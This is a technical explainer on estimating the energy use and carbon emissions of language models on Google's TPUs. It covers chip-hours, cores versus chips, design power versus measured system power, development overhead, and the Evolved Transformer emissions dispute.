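# Estimating the energy use and carbon emissions of language models trained and served on Google's TPU chips

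## What is being estimated, and from what data

A language model's energy use is the electricity that computers use to build and run it. Its carbon emissions are mostly the greenhouse gases that power stations release to generate that electricity. Developers build a language model by *training* it. During training, a large group of chips processes a body of text, often for weeks, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the text well. *Serving*, or inference, means using the finished model to respond to people's prompts.

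Training a model is a single job, while serving it, also called inference, continues for as long as the product does and usually takes more energy in total. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) cites an NVIDIA estimate that 80 to 90% of machine-learning work is inference. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) quotes a 2022 breakdown from Facebook, including its recommendation systems, in which 70% of power goes to inference, 20% to training and 10% to experimentation, meaning the trial runs used to settle on a design. Developers rarely report those trial runs, so published training figures tend to cover only the final run.

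### Chips, hosts and pods

A tensor processing unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designed to multiply large matrices (grids of numbers), the operation that makes up most of the work in a neural network. Google's documentation page *TPU architecture* describes a grid of thousands of small circuits, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The circuits pass their results directly to their neighbours, so the chip does not access memory during a matrix multiplication. Many other companies use graphics processing units (GPUs), which can run a wider range of software but access memory for every calculation.

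A TPU needs an ordinary server, its *host*, to stream data into a queue. The TPU copies the data into its own memory and computes, and the host collects the results. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google arranges the chips it builds for training. Each board holds four TPUs, one host usually serves four TPUs, and since TPU v4 a rack has held 64 chips and their 16 hosts. Fast dedicated links join the chips into a *pod*, Google's word for a TPU supercomputer. A pod of Ironwood chips, the seventh generation, contains 9,216 TPUs and 2,304 hosts.

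| Training chip | Year | TPUs per host | TPUs per pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 4 | 256 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 8 | 1,024 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 4 | 4,096 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 4 | 8,960 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 4 | 9,216 |

A training job can use part of a pod, which Google calls a *slice*, or several pods. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on multiple TPU v5p pods in more than one datacentre. Chips that Google intends mainly for serving come in smaller pods. A TPU v6e pod, for example, has 256 chips, according to Google's *TPU v6e*. The eighth generation has separate chips for training and serving, according to Android Authority's (2026) coverage of its announcement.

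Hosts also draw power, so multiplying a bare chip's watts by the number of chips underestimates the machines' power draw. Google gives slice sizes in chips for some TPU versions and in processor cores for others. A TPU v4 chip has two cores and a TPU v6e chip has one, so mistaking TPU v4 cores for chips doubles the estimate.

### Energy, power and carbon

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a machine that draws 1,000 watts for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). A megawatt-hour (MWh) is 1,000 kWh. Even specialists mix up the two terms. For example, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) calls a quantity in kilowatt-hours "total power".

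Units of arithmetic can cause the same confusion. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. People use "FLOPS" both for a number of such operations and for operations per second. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sensibly uses "exaFLOP" only for a quantity, 10^18 operations, and writes out "per second" for a speed.

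Carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) combines all greenhouse gases into one number, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a set period, such as 100 years. The unit for large amounts is the metric ton (tCO2e), or 1,000 kilograms. Energy use, measured in kilowatt-hours, depends on the machines, the software and the building. Emissions also depend on how the local grid generates its electricity, so two identical training runs can use the same energy but differ several-fold in emissions.

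### The basic formula

Patterson and colleagues reduce the calculation for training to two lines:

energy (kWh) = hours × number of chips × average power per chip (watts) × PUE ÷ 1,000

emissions (tCO2e) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg CO2e per kWh) ÷ 1,000

The first division converts watt-hours to kilowatt-hours, and the second converts kilograms to tons. In an invented example, a thousand chips run for 30 days (720 hours) at an average of 250 watts each, in a datacentre with a PUE of 1.1, on a grid that emits 0.4 kg of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. The energy comes to 198,000 kWh, or 198 MWh, and the emissions to about 79 tCO2e.

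*Chip-hours* are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. Both numbers come from the model's developers, some of whom state them when they introduce a model. Average power per chip should be the power of the whole machine, including the host, divided by its number of chips. Google has published measured averages for several generations in its research papers, and *TPU v4*, another of its documentation pages, lists measured power for that chip. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the total energy a datacentre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computers, so a PUE of 1.1 means a tenth extra for cooling, power conversion and other overhead. Google posts the values for its datacentres every quarter. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity. Google Cloud publishes it for its datacentres, and government agencies publish averages for whole grids,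 but the figure depends on whether one credits Google for the clean energy it buys.

The formula multiplies its factors together, so a 20% error in any one of them changes the result by 20%. Errors in several factors can compound, or they can offset each other and produce a plausible total from incorrect inputs.

For serving, Patterson and colleagues add the number of queries multiplied by the energy used per query. The formula covers *operational* emissions, which come from running the hardware, but not *embodied* emissions, which come from making, transporting, housing and disposing of the hardware.

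### Why outsiders have to estimate

Readings from the machines themselves would make most of this estimation unnecessary, but companies seldom release them for a particular model. Google does publish company-wide totals every year. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's electricity use and greenhouse gas emissions both reached record levels in 2025. These totals cover search, video and cloud customers as well as every AI model, and nobody outside the company can divide them up. Even AI's share of datacentre electricity use is uncertain. Rottenberg and colleagues note that published estimates vary widely, partly because operators find it increasingly hard to separate AI work from the rest.

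The available information is patchy. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues reported that Google had trained its BERT model on 16 TPU chips for 96 hours. They also listed 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours for OpenAI's GPT-2, based on a Reddit comment by its developers. They left the energy and carbon entries for both runs blank because Google had published nothing about the power its chips drew. Google has since published much of that information, but Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Misinformation by Omission* that transparency about the environmental impact of AI models has declined as the models have grown. Demand for numbers has not fallen, and they describe rough estimates that lost their context as they spread and became misinformation.

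### Three routes to a figure

Companies that run the machines can measure their power use directly. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for Gemini, Google's AI assistant, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They identified the machines that served each model and took hourly average readings from the power supplies of the hosts and the chip trays. They multiplied those readings by the time each machine was assigned to the model, including idle time, and by PUE. Then they added up the results and divided by the number of prompts. This method uses the basic formula with measured power.

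A metered energy figure still depends on its *measurement boundary*, the list of equipment and activities whose energy it includes. One team may count only the chips, while another may also count the hosts, the cooling, and the spare machines kept ready for busy hours. Elsworth and colleagues attribute much of the tenfold difference between published estimates for similar tasks to differences in this boundary. They also cite the average energy figure for a ChatGPT prompt that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in June 2025. He did not say what the figure covered, so nobody can properly compare it with others.

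Outsiders more often multiply hours by power. Rottenberg and colleagues describe this as the usual method for training figures and call it a sort of reverse engineering. The quality of the estimate depends on the power value. Patterson and colleagues think the average power from several similar models is probably good enough. Many estimators lack such an average and use *thermal design power* (TDP), the worst-case power that a chip's cooling must handle. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, takes design power from vendors' specifications for all chips, including Google's, and uses default values for PUE and the grid where providers disclose nothing better. Design power is easy to look up but is a poor guide to average power because, as Schneider and colleagues point out, real consumption varies a good deal with the software and with how busy the chips are.

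An estimator can also start from the number of operations instead of chip hours and watts. Schneider and colleagues measured the power of Google's TPUs in service and counted the operations they performed, using totals recorded for each chip every five minutes. They added the emissions from manufacturing and calculated grams of CO2e per exaFLOP for each TPU version, a rate they named *compute carbon intensity* (CCI). If a developer has published the number of operations in a training run, multiplying it by the CCI gives an estimate of the emissions. However, the CCI is an average over everything Google runs on that TPU version, and a given model may use the hardware more or less efficiently than average. Huang and Patterson (2026), in *AI infrastructure efficiency*, warn that their CCI figures "do not represent model-level emissions".

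Large exponents also make unit errors easy. Jouppi and colleagues apply the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and get 83 million grams of CO2e, which they then restate as 83 million metric tons. A million grams is one metric ton, so the correct figure is 83 metric tons.

When chip-hours and a count of operations are both public, making a separate estimate from each is a useful check because the two calculations share few inputs. A large gap between the results suggests a mistake or an unusual use of the chips.

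### How the methods developed

Strubell and colleagues began this line of work for language models in 2019. They ran several models on their own GPUs for up to a day each and sampled the power drawn by the GPUs, the main processor and the memory. They took the length of a full training run from the original papers, then applied a world-average PUE and the US average for carbon emissions per unit of electricity. *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) introduced an online calculator. A user enters the type of hardware, the training time and the region, and the calculator fills in the rest from public data, assuming that each datacentre draws on its local grid. The calculator's makers called the result "simply an approximation". A second calculator, Green Algorithms, followed in 2020.

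Google replied in 2021, when Patterson and colleagues published measured power for whole machines with TPU v2 and v3 chips and calculated the footprint of five large models, four from Google and one from OpenAI. They also revised an estimate by Strubell and colleagues for an automated search for better model designs. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search trained full-size models, but Google's researchers had used small stand-ins, which was hard to tell from their paper. Patterson and colleagues concluded that developers should measure and report energy use themselves, because even careful outsiders make mistakes when they estimate it afterwards. The two groups also cooperated. Strubell suggested adding the five large models, and the calculator by Lacoste and colleagues uses Google's power values for its TPU entries.

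Google's more recent disclosures concern hardware and serving. Schneider and colleagues published their life-cycle study of five TPU versions in February 2025. Elsworth and colleagues published their Gemini measurements in August 2025 and left training to future work. In April 2026, Huang and Patterson added Ironwood to the CCI figures and updated those for older chips. None of the three publications gives the training energy of any Gemini model, so outsiders still have to estimate it from chip-hours or a count of operations.

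## Counting chip-hours and core-hours

Chip-hours are easiest to count when developers publish the number of chips and the length of the run. Google trained T5, a 2019 language model with 11 billion parameters, on 512 TPU v3 chips for 20 days, according to Patterson and colleagues. The run therefore used 512 × 20 × 24 = 245,760 chip-hours. The split between chips and hours does not affect the energy, so two weeks on 10,000 chips count the same as 20 weeks on 1,000.

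The hours should cover the whole time the run occupies the chips, because chips still draw power while they wait for data, restart after a fault or save a copy of the partly trained model. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* uses "goodput" to mean the productive part of this time. An estimate based on goodput alone is too low.

A cloud bill is another source of chip time. The quantity on the bill is safer to use than a figure worked back from the cost, because the price per chip-hour depends on the customer's commitment. In 2024, Google Cloud's prices for TPU v5p started at $4.20 per chip-hour, so $42,000 at that rate bought 10,000 chip-hours. A customer with a three-year commitment paid as little as $1.89 and got about 22,000 for the same money.

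Older bills need more care because Google used to charge by the machine. An archived version of Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing* has a worked example at $4.50 an hour per TPU machine, and a TPU v2 machine had four chips. Strubell and colleagues put the cloud cost of training BERT on 16 TPU chips for 96 hours at up to $6,912, which is 16 × 96 × $4.50. They appear to have priced each chip as a four-chip machine. The four machines needed would have cost $1,728.

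### Cores, chips and product names

Many papers and product names give the number of cores instead of chips. A TPU core, which Google calls a TensorCore, is a processor with its own matrix-multiplying circuits. The table below draws on Google's documentation, including Google Cloud's *TPU v3*, *TPU v5e*, *TPU v5p* and *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. Peak speeds are in trillions of operations per second for 16-bit numbers, the format the later calculations assume.

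| TPU version | Cores per chip | Example of a name | What the number counts | Chips in the example | Peak speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 2 | v2-8 | cores | 4 | 46 |
| v3 | 2 | v3-8 | cores | 4 | 123 |
| v4 | 2 | v4-8 | cores | 4 | 275 |
| v5e | 1 | v5litepod-8 | chips | 8 | 197 |
| v5p | 2 | v5p-32 | cores | 16 | 459 |
| v6e (Trillium) | 1 | v6e-8 | cores, and so also chips | 8 | 918 |
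| TPU7x (Ironwood) | 2 | tpu7x-standard-4t | chips per machine | 4 | 2,307 |

In the table's slice names, such as v3-8 and v5p-32, the final number is usually the core count, while in machine-type names, such as tpu7x-standard-4t, it is the chip count. TPU v5p has both kinds of name. According to Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family*, one ct5p-hightpu-4t machine has four v5p chips. The slice name for the same hardware is v5p-8. Google Cloud sets customers' quotas in cores but bills them by the chip.

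A slice's topology, the arrangement of its chips in a grid, avoids the ambiguity because multiplying its dimensions gives the number of chips for every TPU version. A 4x4x8 slice, for example, has 128 chips.

According to Google Cloud, JAX, a programming library that many TPU users rely on, treats each Ironwood chip as two "devices". On TPU v4 and v5p, a chip's two cores behave as one, so each chip counts as one device. A paper's count of 1,024 devices therefore corresponds to 1,024 chips on v5p but 512 on Ironwood.

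The number of cores per chip is not settled yet for the eighth generation. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives two for TPU 8i, the serving version, but no number for TPU 8t, the training version. In November 2026, Google Cloud still listed both as "coming soon".

### What the mistake costs

Google trained the chatbot model Meena in December 2019. Patterson and colleagues report that the training used 1,024 TPU v3 chips for 30 days, with an average system power of 289 watts per chip, a PUE of 1.09 and a grid that emitted 0.415 kg of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. Those chips have 2,048 cores, so multiplying the per-chip power by the number of cores would double the energy and emissions estimates.

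| Count used with 289 watts | Hours | Energy (MWh) | Emissions (tCO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 chips (correct) | 737,280 | 232 | 96 |
| 2,048 cores, taken for chips | 1,474,560 | 465 | 193 |
| 1,024 chips, taken for cores and halved | 368,640 | 116 | 48 |

Core-hours work if the power is also per core, in this case 144.5 watts. The error comes from mixing per-core and per-chip figures. Someone used to halving the number in v3 names can also make it by reading v6e-256 as 128 chips when it has 256.

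A count of operations can sometimes reveal the error. Patterson and colleagues give 1.12 × 10^23 operations for Meena. Over 737,280 chip-hours, that averages 42 trillion operations per second per chip, or 34% of the TPU v3's peak. Mistakenly doubling the hours would lower the result to 17% of peak, and halving them would raise it to 69%. The 69% figure is suspect because it is higher than any that Patterson and colleagues measured. The 17% figure is low but possible, so this check could miss a doubling.

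### Deriving the hours when nobody has published them

Developers who do not publish chip time may still publish the size of the model and of its training data. For a *dense* model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a standard rule gives the number of operations:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process one token (a word or part of a word), a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter for each token. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, this gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 that OpenAI published.

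The chip time follows from the speed at which the chips work:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak speed per chip × utilisation × 3,600)

Peak speed is measured in operations per second, and dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours. *Utilisation* is the achieved speed as a share of the peak. Chips never run at peak speed for long because they have to wait for data from memory and from each other.

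Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, describe a suitable example, OLMo 2 13B. The Allen Institute for AI trained this 13-billion-parameter model on 5.6 trillion tokens, using GPUs. The rule gives 6 × 13 billion × 5.6 trillion, or 4.37 × 10^23 operations. If the institute had used TPU v5p chips, with a peak of 459 trillion operations per second, the run would have taken roughly this long:

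| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Days on 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 881,000 | 36 |
| 40% | 661,000 | 27 |
| 50% | 529,000 | 22 |

Estimates commonly assume that chips run at 30% to 50% of peak speed, and the low end gives 67% more chip-hours than the high end. Real runs can fall outside this range. Speeds measured by Patterson and colleagues imply that T5 ran at 37% of peak on TPU v3 and that Switch Transformer, another large Google model, ran at 28%. A much smaller translation model reached 63% on TPU v2, 50% on TPU v3 and 34% on TPU v4, probably because a small model cannot keep a faster chip busy. These runs date from 2018 to 2021, and newer software may use the chips more efficiently.

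The usual range of 30% to 50% of peak speed is too high for GPT-3. Patterson and colleagues had no training time for the model, so they calculated one. OpenAI told them that each of its V100 GPUs ran the model at 24.6 trillion operations per second, which is 20% of the V100's peak. At that speed, training took 3.5 million GPU-hours, or 14.8 days on 10,000 GPUs. They took the GPU count from an NVIDIA press release. An outsider who assumed 30% to 50% would have estimated 1.4 to 2.3 million GPU-hours, which is at least a third too low.

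The peak speed also has to match the number format used in training. Ironwood's peak is 2,307 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and twice that for 8-bit numbers, so using the wrong peak halves or doubles the estimated hours. Gupta and Mugazambi give TPU 8t's peak only for 4-bit numbers. Developers do not usually train a whole model in that format, so using that peak would make the estimated hours far too low.

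### Sparse models

For *sparse* models, also called mixture-of-experts models, the rule should include only the *active* parameters, the ones that a given token passes through. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Switch Transformer has 1.5 trillion parameters but uses about 0.1% of them on each token, so counting all of them would overstate the number of operations about a thousandfold.

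Measurements by Morrison and colleagues support using active parameters. Their sparse model, OLMoE, has 7 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active. It used 54 MWh for 5 trillion tokens, or about 11 MWh per trillion. A dense model with 1 billion parameters used 10 MWh per trillion, and a dense model with 7 billion used 39. They attribute the small difference between OLMoE and the 1-billion-parameter model to the extra work of routing tokens to experts.

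If a developer announces only a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count, outsiders have little basis for estimating how many parameters are active for each token. The active share was 0.1% in Switch Transformer and about 14% in OLMoE, so there is no typical value to assume.

### Work outside the final run

Published chip-hours rarely include abandoned runs or the trial runs in which developers test settings, designs and data mixtures on small models. The formula based on operations leaves out all these runs, as well as any part of the final run that developers had to repeat after a fault.

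Morrison and colleagues published what they believe is the first measurement of the energy used to develop large language models. Developing the OLMo series took 813 runs and 459 MWh, about 50% of the 913 MWh used by the final training runs. For the 13-billion-parameter model, development used 116 MWh and final training 230 MWh, also about 50%. For the sparse model, the figures were 19 MWh and 54 MWh, or about 35%. They metered only the GPUs, so the absolute figures are too low, but this should affect the ratios much less.

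Development took 680,000 of the project's 1.65 million GPU-hours, so counting hours instead of energy would put the overhead at 70%. However, the remaining 970,000 hours are too few to account for 913 MWh. Using that much energy in those hours would take an average of 940 watts per GPU, while an H100 at its 700-watt maximum and a PUE of 1.2 comes to 840. The hour count probably omits some of the final runs, one of which took place on a different supercomputer, so the energy-based figure of 50% is safer.

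The figure still comes from one project, at an institute whose largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters. Facebook's 2022 breakdown happens to give the same ratio, with half as much power used for experimentation as for training. Patterson and colleagues mention an automated search for fast models in which exploration added an overhead of about 100% to the final training.

For small models the overhead can be enormous. Strubell and colleagues examined the logs of their own project to develop a model that analyses the grammar of sentences. Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours, but the project ran 4,789 jobs over 172 days and used 239,942 GPU-hours, about 2,000 times as much. Researchers can train a small model in full again and again, but not one that takes a month on thousands of chips. Developers of large models therefore experiment on smaller ones, which reduces the overhead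 as a share of the total.

A reasonable approach is to estimate the final run first, then add 50% to 100% for development as a separate line. For the OLMo example on TPU v5p at 40% utilisation, this raises the total from 661,000 chip-hours to roughly 1.0 to 1.3 million. The development experiments may have run on different chips from the final model.

*Post-training*, the further training that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant that follows instructions, should also be counted separately. Some of it is ordinary training on example responses, and the usual rule of six operations works if the number of tokens is known. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many responses and learns from the ones that score well. That rule does not cover writing the responses, which is the same work as serving and usually runs at a much lower utilisation than training.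 Post-training may also run on different chips from earlier training. Gupta and Mugazambi present TPU 8t as the chip for the first, main stage of training and TPU 8i as the chip for post-training and serving, so one model could have chip-hours on both.

### The Evolved Transformer search

The best-known dispute over chip time concerns an experiment of this preparatory kind. In 2019 researchers at Google published the Evolved Transformer, a more efficient variant of the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. They found it by *neural architecture search*, in which a program generates candidate designs, trains each one for a while and drops the weaker ones. The search went through 15,000 candidates, of which more than 13,000 were eliminated at the first check. The researchers reported 979 million training steps in total. In each step, a model processes one batch of text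 and adjusts its parameters.

Strubell and colleagues estimated what the search would have emitted on P100 GPUs in an average datacentre. The large version of the original Transformer had taken 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight P100s, or 0.00028 hours per step. At that rate, 979 million steps would have taken 274,120 hours on an eight-GPU machine, or 2.2 million GPU-hours. They multiplied those hours by the machine's power draw of 1,515 watts and a PUE of 1.58 to get 656 MWh. At the average emissions rate of US electricity, that much energy would have emitted 626,155 pounds of CO2e, or 284 tCO2e.

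Those were full-size steps, but the search used a small *proxy task*. Google's researchers trained the base size of the Transformer, which takes 2.3 times less time per step than the large one. They also used batches of 4,096 tokens instead of 32,768, so each candidate needed one processor, not the eight that Strubell and colleagues had assumed. Together these differences reduce the estimate by a factor of 18.7. Patterson and colleagues, who included all the researchers behind the search, began with this correction and got 15.2 tCO2e for the same GPUs, datacentre and grid.

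They then replaced the hypothetical hardware in the estimate with the real hardware. The search had run on 200 TPU v2 chips for 6.8 days in Google's Georgia datacentre, at 208 watts per chip. The TPUs needed 3.6 times fewer hours than P100s but drew slightly more power than Strubell and colleagues had assumed for each GPU, so they used 3.3 times less energy overall. The datacentre's PUE was 1.10. Georgia's electricity was about as carbon-intensive as the US average, so using the local grid's figure barely changed the emissions estimate.

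| Correction | Divides the estimate by | Remaining tCO2e |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | – | 284 |
| Base-size model, not the large one | 2.3 | 122 |
| One processor per candidate, not eight | 8 | 15.2 |
| TPU v2 chips, not P100 GPUs | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| PUE of 1.10, not 1.58 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Georgia's grid, not the US average | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The final figure is 88 times smaller than the first. Only the factor of 18.7 corrects a mistake. Strubell and colleagues had said they were modelling GPUs and average conditions, and the remaining factor of 4.7 is the difference between those conditions and Google's.

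Google had an interest in a low estimate, but outsiders can check most of the factor of 18.7 because it is based on published step counts, batch sizes and training speeds. The factor of 4.7 depends more on trusting Google's figures, especially for the power of its chips. It may even be too small, because Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 271 watts per GPU for whole P100 machines, while Strubell and colleagues had used 189. With the higher value, a search on GPUs would have emitted about 22 tCO2e instead of 15.2.

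Strubell and colleagues had published almost exactly the right chip time. Another row of their table lists 32,623 hours for the search on TPU v2, and 200 chips running for 6.8 days comes to 32,640 chip-hours. They had no power figure for TPUs, so they gave emissions only in the GPU row. They also wrote that the base model trained on one TPU "core", where the search paper uses "chip". A reader who took "core" literally and converted cores to chips would have halved the correct number.

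The first misunderstanding led to a second. Strubell and colleagues had listed the 626,155 pounds under the heading "Training one model", and press reports treated it as the normal amount emitted by training a language model. Strubell and colleagues estimated that training the large Transformer once emitted 192 pounds. Developers do not repeat an architecture search for every model, so its emissions should be attributed to all the models that use the result, including Meena. Patterson and colleagues calculate that the more efficient design saved 48.5 tCO2e in Meena's training alone, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

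## How much power a TPU draws

Multiplying chip-hours by watts per chip gives energy, but Google has published wattages for the same chip that differ by a factor of two. Its research papers give 450, 220 and 283 watts for TPU v3. All three figures are correct because each describes a different quantity.

### Design power, chip power and system power

The 450-watt figure is thermal design power, the worst case that engineers size the cooling and power supply for. A working chip normally draws much less.

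TPU v3 chips running Google's own applications drew an average of 220 watts each, according to measurements Google published in a 2023 research paper on TPU v4. This figure covers the chip and its memory, which share a package, but not the host computer.

The 283 watts is system power per chip, the kind of value the basic formula requires. Patterson and colleagues measured the power of whole machines, including hosts, fans and network interfaces, during the training of four large models, and divided it by the number of chips.

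All values in the table are in watts. A dash means the sources used here give no figure, and "est." marks an estimate explained below.

| TPU version | Design power per chip | Chip with memory, no host | System power per chip | System power per core | Basis of the system figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 280 | – | 221 | 111 | three training workloads |
| v3 | 450 | 220 | 283 | 142 | four models in training |
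| v4i | – | 75 | 148 | – | fleet mean |
| v4 | – | 164 (fleet), 170 (applications), 197 and 206 (benchmarks) | 292 | 146 | fleet mean |
| v5e | – | 66 | 146 | 146 | fleet mean |
| v5p | – | 331 | 544 | 272 | fleet mean |
| v6e | – | 153 | 272 | 272 | fleet mean |
| Ironwood | 940 (est.) | – | 745 (est.) | 370 (est.) | ratios to v5p |

The fleet means come from Schneider and colleagues, who averaged over every machine of a given type in Google's datacentres for a representative month, such as October 2024. A machine consists of one tray for the host and one or two for the TPUs, and each tray has its own power supply with a sensor. Schneider and colleagues summed the sensors' five-minute average readings for each machine and included an estimated 4% for losses in the rectifiers, which convert alternating to direct current. TPU v4i is a 2020 chip that Google has used for serving.

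These figures exclude racks and network equipment outside the trays, but for TPU v4 the omitted power is probably small. According to Google, the whole optical network that links the chips uses less than 3% of a v4 supercomputer's power. Some of that equipment plugs into the trays, so the figures already include it.

### Why design power misleads

Using design power instead of measured system power overstates a TPU v2's draw by 27% and a TPU v3's by 59%. Training T5 took 245,760 chip-hours on TPU v3 at an average of 310 watts per chip, which comes to 76 MWh before datacentre overhead. Using the chip's design power of 450 watts would give 111 MWh, which is 45% too high.

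A second mistake offsets part of this error. Design power covers only the chip, while the measured 283 watts also includes a share of the host. For the chip alone, the design power of 450 watts is about twice the measured 220 watts. Schneider and colleagues also warn against using design power for TPUs, but they put it at two to six times the actual average in one passage and two to three times in another.

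Design power predicts actual power draw better for GPUs than for TPUs, which may be why so many estimators use it. NVIDIA's V100 has a design power of 300 watts, and Patterson and colleagues report a system average of 330 watts per GPU for GPT-3, so design power was slightly too low. They attribute the difference between the two kinds of chip to features that the TPUs of the time lacked. A V100 can raise its clock speed when it is drawing less than its power limit, which keeps its consumption close to that limit. Early TPUs could not do this, so their cooling had to allow for a worst case that ordinary work seldom approached.

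Even for GPUs, how closely average power matches design power depends on the task. In tests by Google, NVIDIA's A100, with a design power of 400 watts, averaged 380 watts when training BERT, a language model, but 273 watts when training ResNet, an image-recognition model. On the same benchmarks, a TPU v4 chip with its memory drew slightly less power for BERT (197 watts) than for ResNet (206 watts), so the ratio of power between two tasks on one kind of chip may not hold on another.

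Newer TPUs may run closer to their design power. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) lists automatic adjustment of voltage and clock speed among the Ironwood chip's features. Design power is also no longer a single number. A Google tutorial at the chip-design conference Hot Chips (2025) describes TPU racks with a "baseline TDP" mode for continuous operation and a "High TDP" mode that lets the chips reach peak performance. The racks also cap the chips' power so that a job cannot exceed what the datacentre can supply. A design power given for a recent TPU could describe either mode, so it is worth checking which.

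### The host's share

A chip-only figure, by contrast, is too low. The average TPU v4 machine has four chips and draws 1,167 watts, or about 292 watts per chip. Without the host, the figure is 164 watts per chip, so an estimate that uses it leaves out 44% of the machine's power.

| TPU version | Machine (W) | Chips per machine | All chips, without host (W) | Remainder (W) | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
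| v4i | 1,184 | 8 | 600 | 584 | 49% |
| v5e | 1,171 | 8 | 528 | 643 | 55% |
| v6e | 2,173 | 8 | 1,224 | 949 | 44% |
| v4 | 1,167 | 4 | 656 | 511 | 44% |
| v5p | 2,176 | 4 | 1,324 | 852 | 39% |

Power per chip depends as much on the number of chips in a machine as on the machine's wattage. Google's documents describe some TPU versions in machines of more than one size, and dividing a v6e machine's 2,173 watts by four chips instead of eight would double the result. The lifetime emissions per chip published by Schneider and colleagues provide a check on the system power calculated here. Assuming each chip draws that power for six years, and using their PUE and carbon intensity, gives emissions within 0.3% of their location-based figures for all five versions.

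A host draws several hundred watts whichever chips it serves, so its share of total power is smallest for v5p, whose chips draw the most, and largest for v5e, whose chips draw the least. The power not drawn by the chips is about 300 watts higher for v6e than for v5e, although each host serves eight chips in both cases. One likely reason is that the v6e host has 1,536 GiB of memory, while the v5e host has 512 GiB.

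The correction factor for a chip-only figure is about 1.6 for v5p, 1.8 for v4 and v6e, 2.0 for v4i and 2.2 for v5e. The factor for v3 looks smaller, at about 1.3 (283 watts ÷ 220 watts), but the 283 watts comes from training large models and the 220 from a mixture of applications, so the ratio also reflects differences in workload.

Ironwood machines probably resemble v5p machines in this respect. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports that Google's liquid-cooled racks have one host tray for each tray of four TPUs, while its air-cooled racks have one for every two TPU trays. Ironwood is liquid-cooled, so each host should serve four chips.

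### Power per core

Converting core-hours to energy requires the power per core, which is system power per chip divided by the number of cores per chip. Including its share of the host's power, a core draws about 146 watts on TPU v4 and v5e, and about 272 watts on v5p and v6e.

"Core" here means a TensorCore. TPUs also have SparseCores, small processors that mainly speed up table look-ups in recommendation systems. Ironwood has two TensorCores and four SparseCores per chip, according to Google Cloud. Only the TensorCores should be counted when calculating power per core, because dividing by all six cores would give a third of the correct figure. SparseCores also draw little power, about 5% of the total on TPU v4.

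### Idle and busy machines

A fleet mean covers busy, lightly loaded and idle machines. A training job keeps its machines busy, so they should draw more power than the mean. Schneider and colleagues measured two medium-sized post-training jobs on v5e and v6e, running each job several times on 32 machines. One job was fine-tuning on example responses, and the other was reinforcement learning from human feedback.

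| TPU version | Fleet mean per machine | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | 1,171 W | 1,386 W (+18%) | 1,728 W (+48%) |
| v6e | 2,173 W | 2,589 W (+19%) | 3,156 W (+45%) |

Reinforcement learning drew 173 watts per chip on v5e and 324 on v6e. Fine-tuning drew about a quarter more, at 216 and 395 watts. The percentages by which the jobs exceeded the fleet mean are also similar for v5e and v6e, which is some reason to apply them to other TPUs. But they come from only two jobs, and neither was pretraining, which takes most of a large model's chip-hours.

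Machines use a lot of power even when idle. Schneider and colleagues cite an estimate that idle machines draw about 60% of their average power, which would be roughly 700 watts for a v5e machine. Measurements of the chips alone show a similar pattern. Google lists 90 watts for an idle v4 chip with its memory, compared with an average of 170 watts in use. For v3, the figures are 123 and 220 watts.

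These figures also give a rough idea of how busy the fleet was. If idle machines draw 60% of the fleet's mean power and working machines draw 118% to 148%, then machines must work between about 45% and 70% of the time. This calculation is simplified, since it treats every machine as either idle or as busy as in one of the two jobs, but it suggests that idle time lowers the fleet mean considerably.

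Idle power also matters during a training job. Machines draw a little under half as much power while waiting as they do while working, so a job that spends a tenth of its time waiting uses only 5 or 6% less energy than if it had worked throughout. Leaving the waiting time out of the chip-hours would lower the estimate by 10%.

The power a busy chip draws also depends on the workload. Across Google's own applications, a v4 chip with its memory drew between 121 and 192 watts, with an average of 170. The 197 and 206 watts from the two benchmarks are 16% and 21% above that average. Google's paper describes them as 2 to 8% higher than its application measurements, which is true only relative to the 192-watt maximum.

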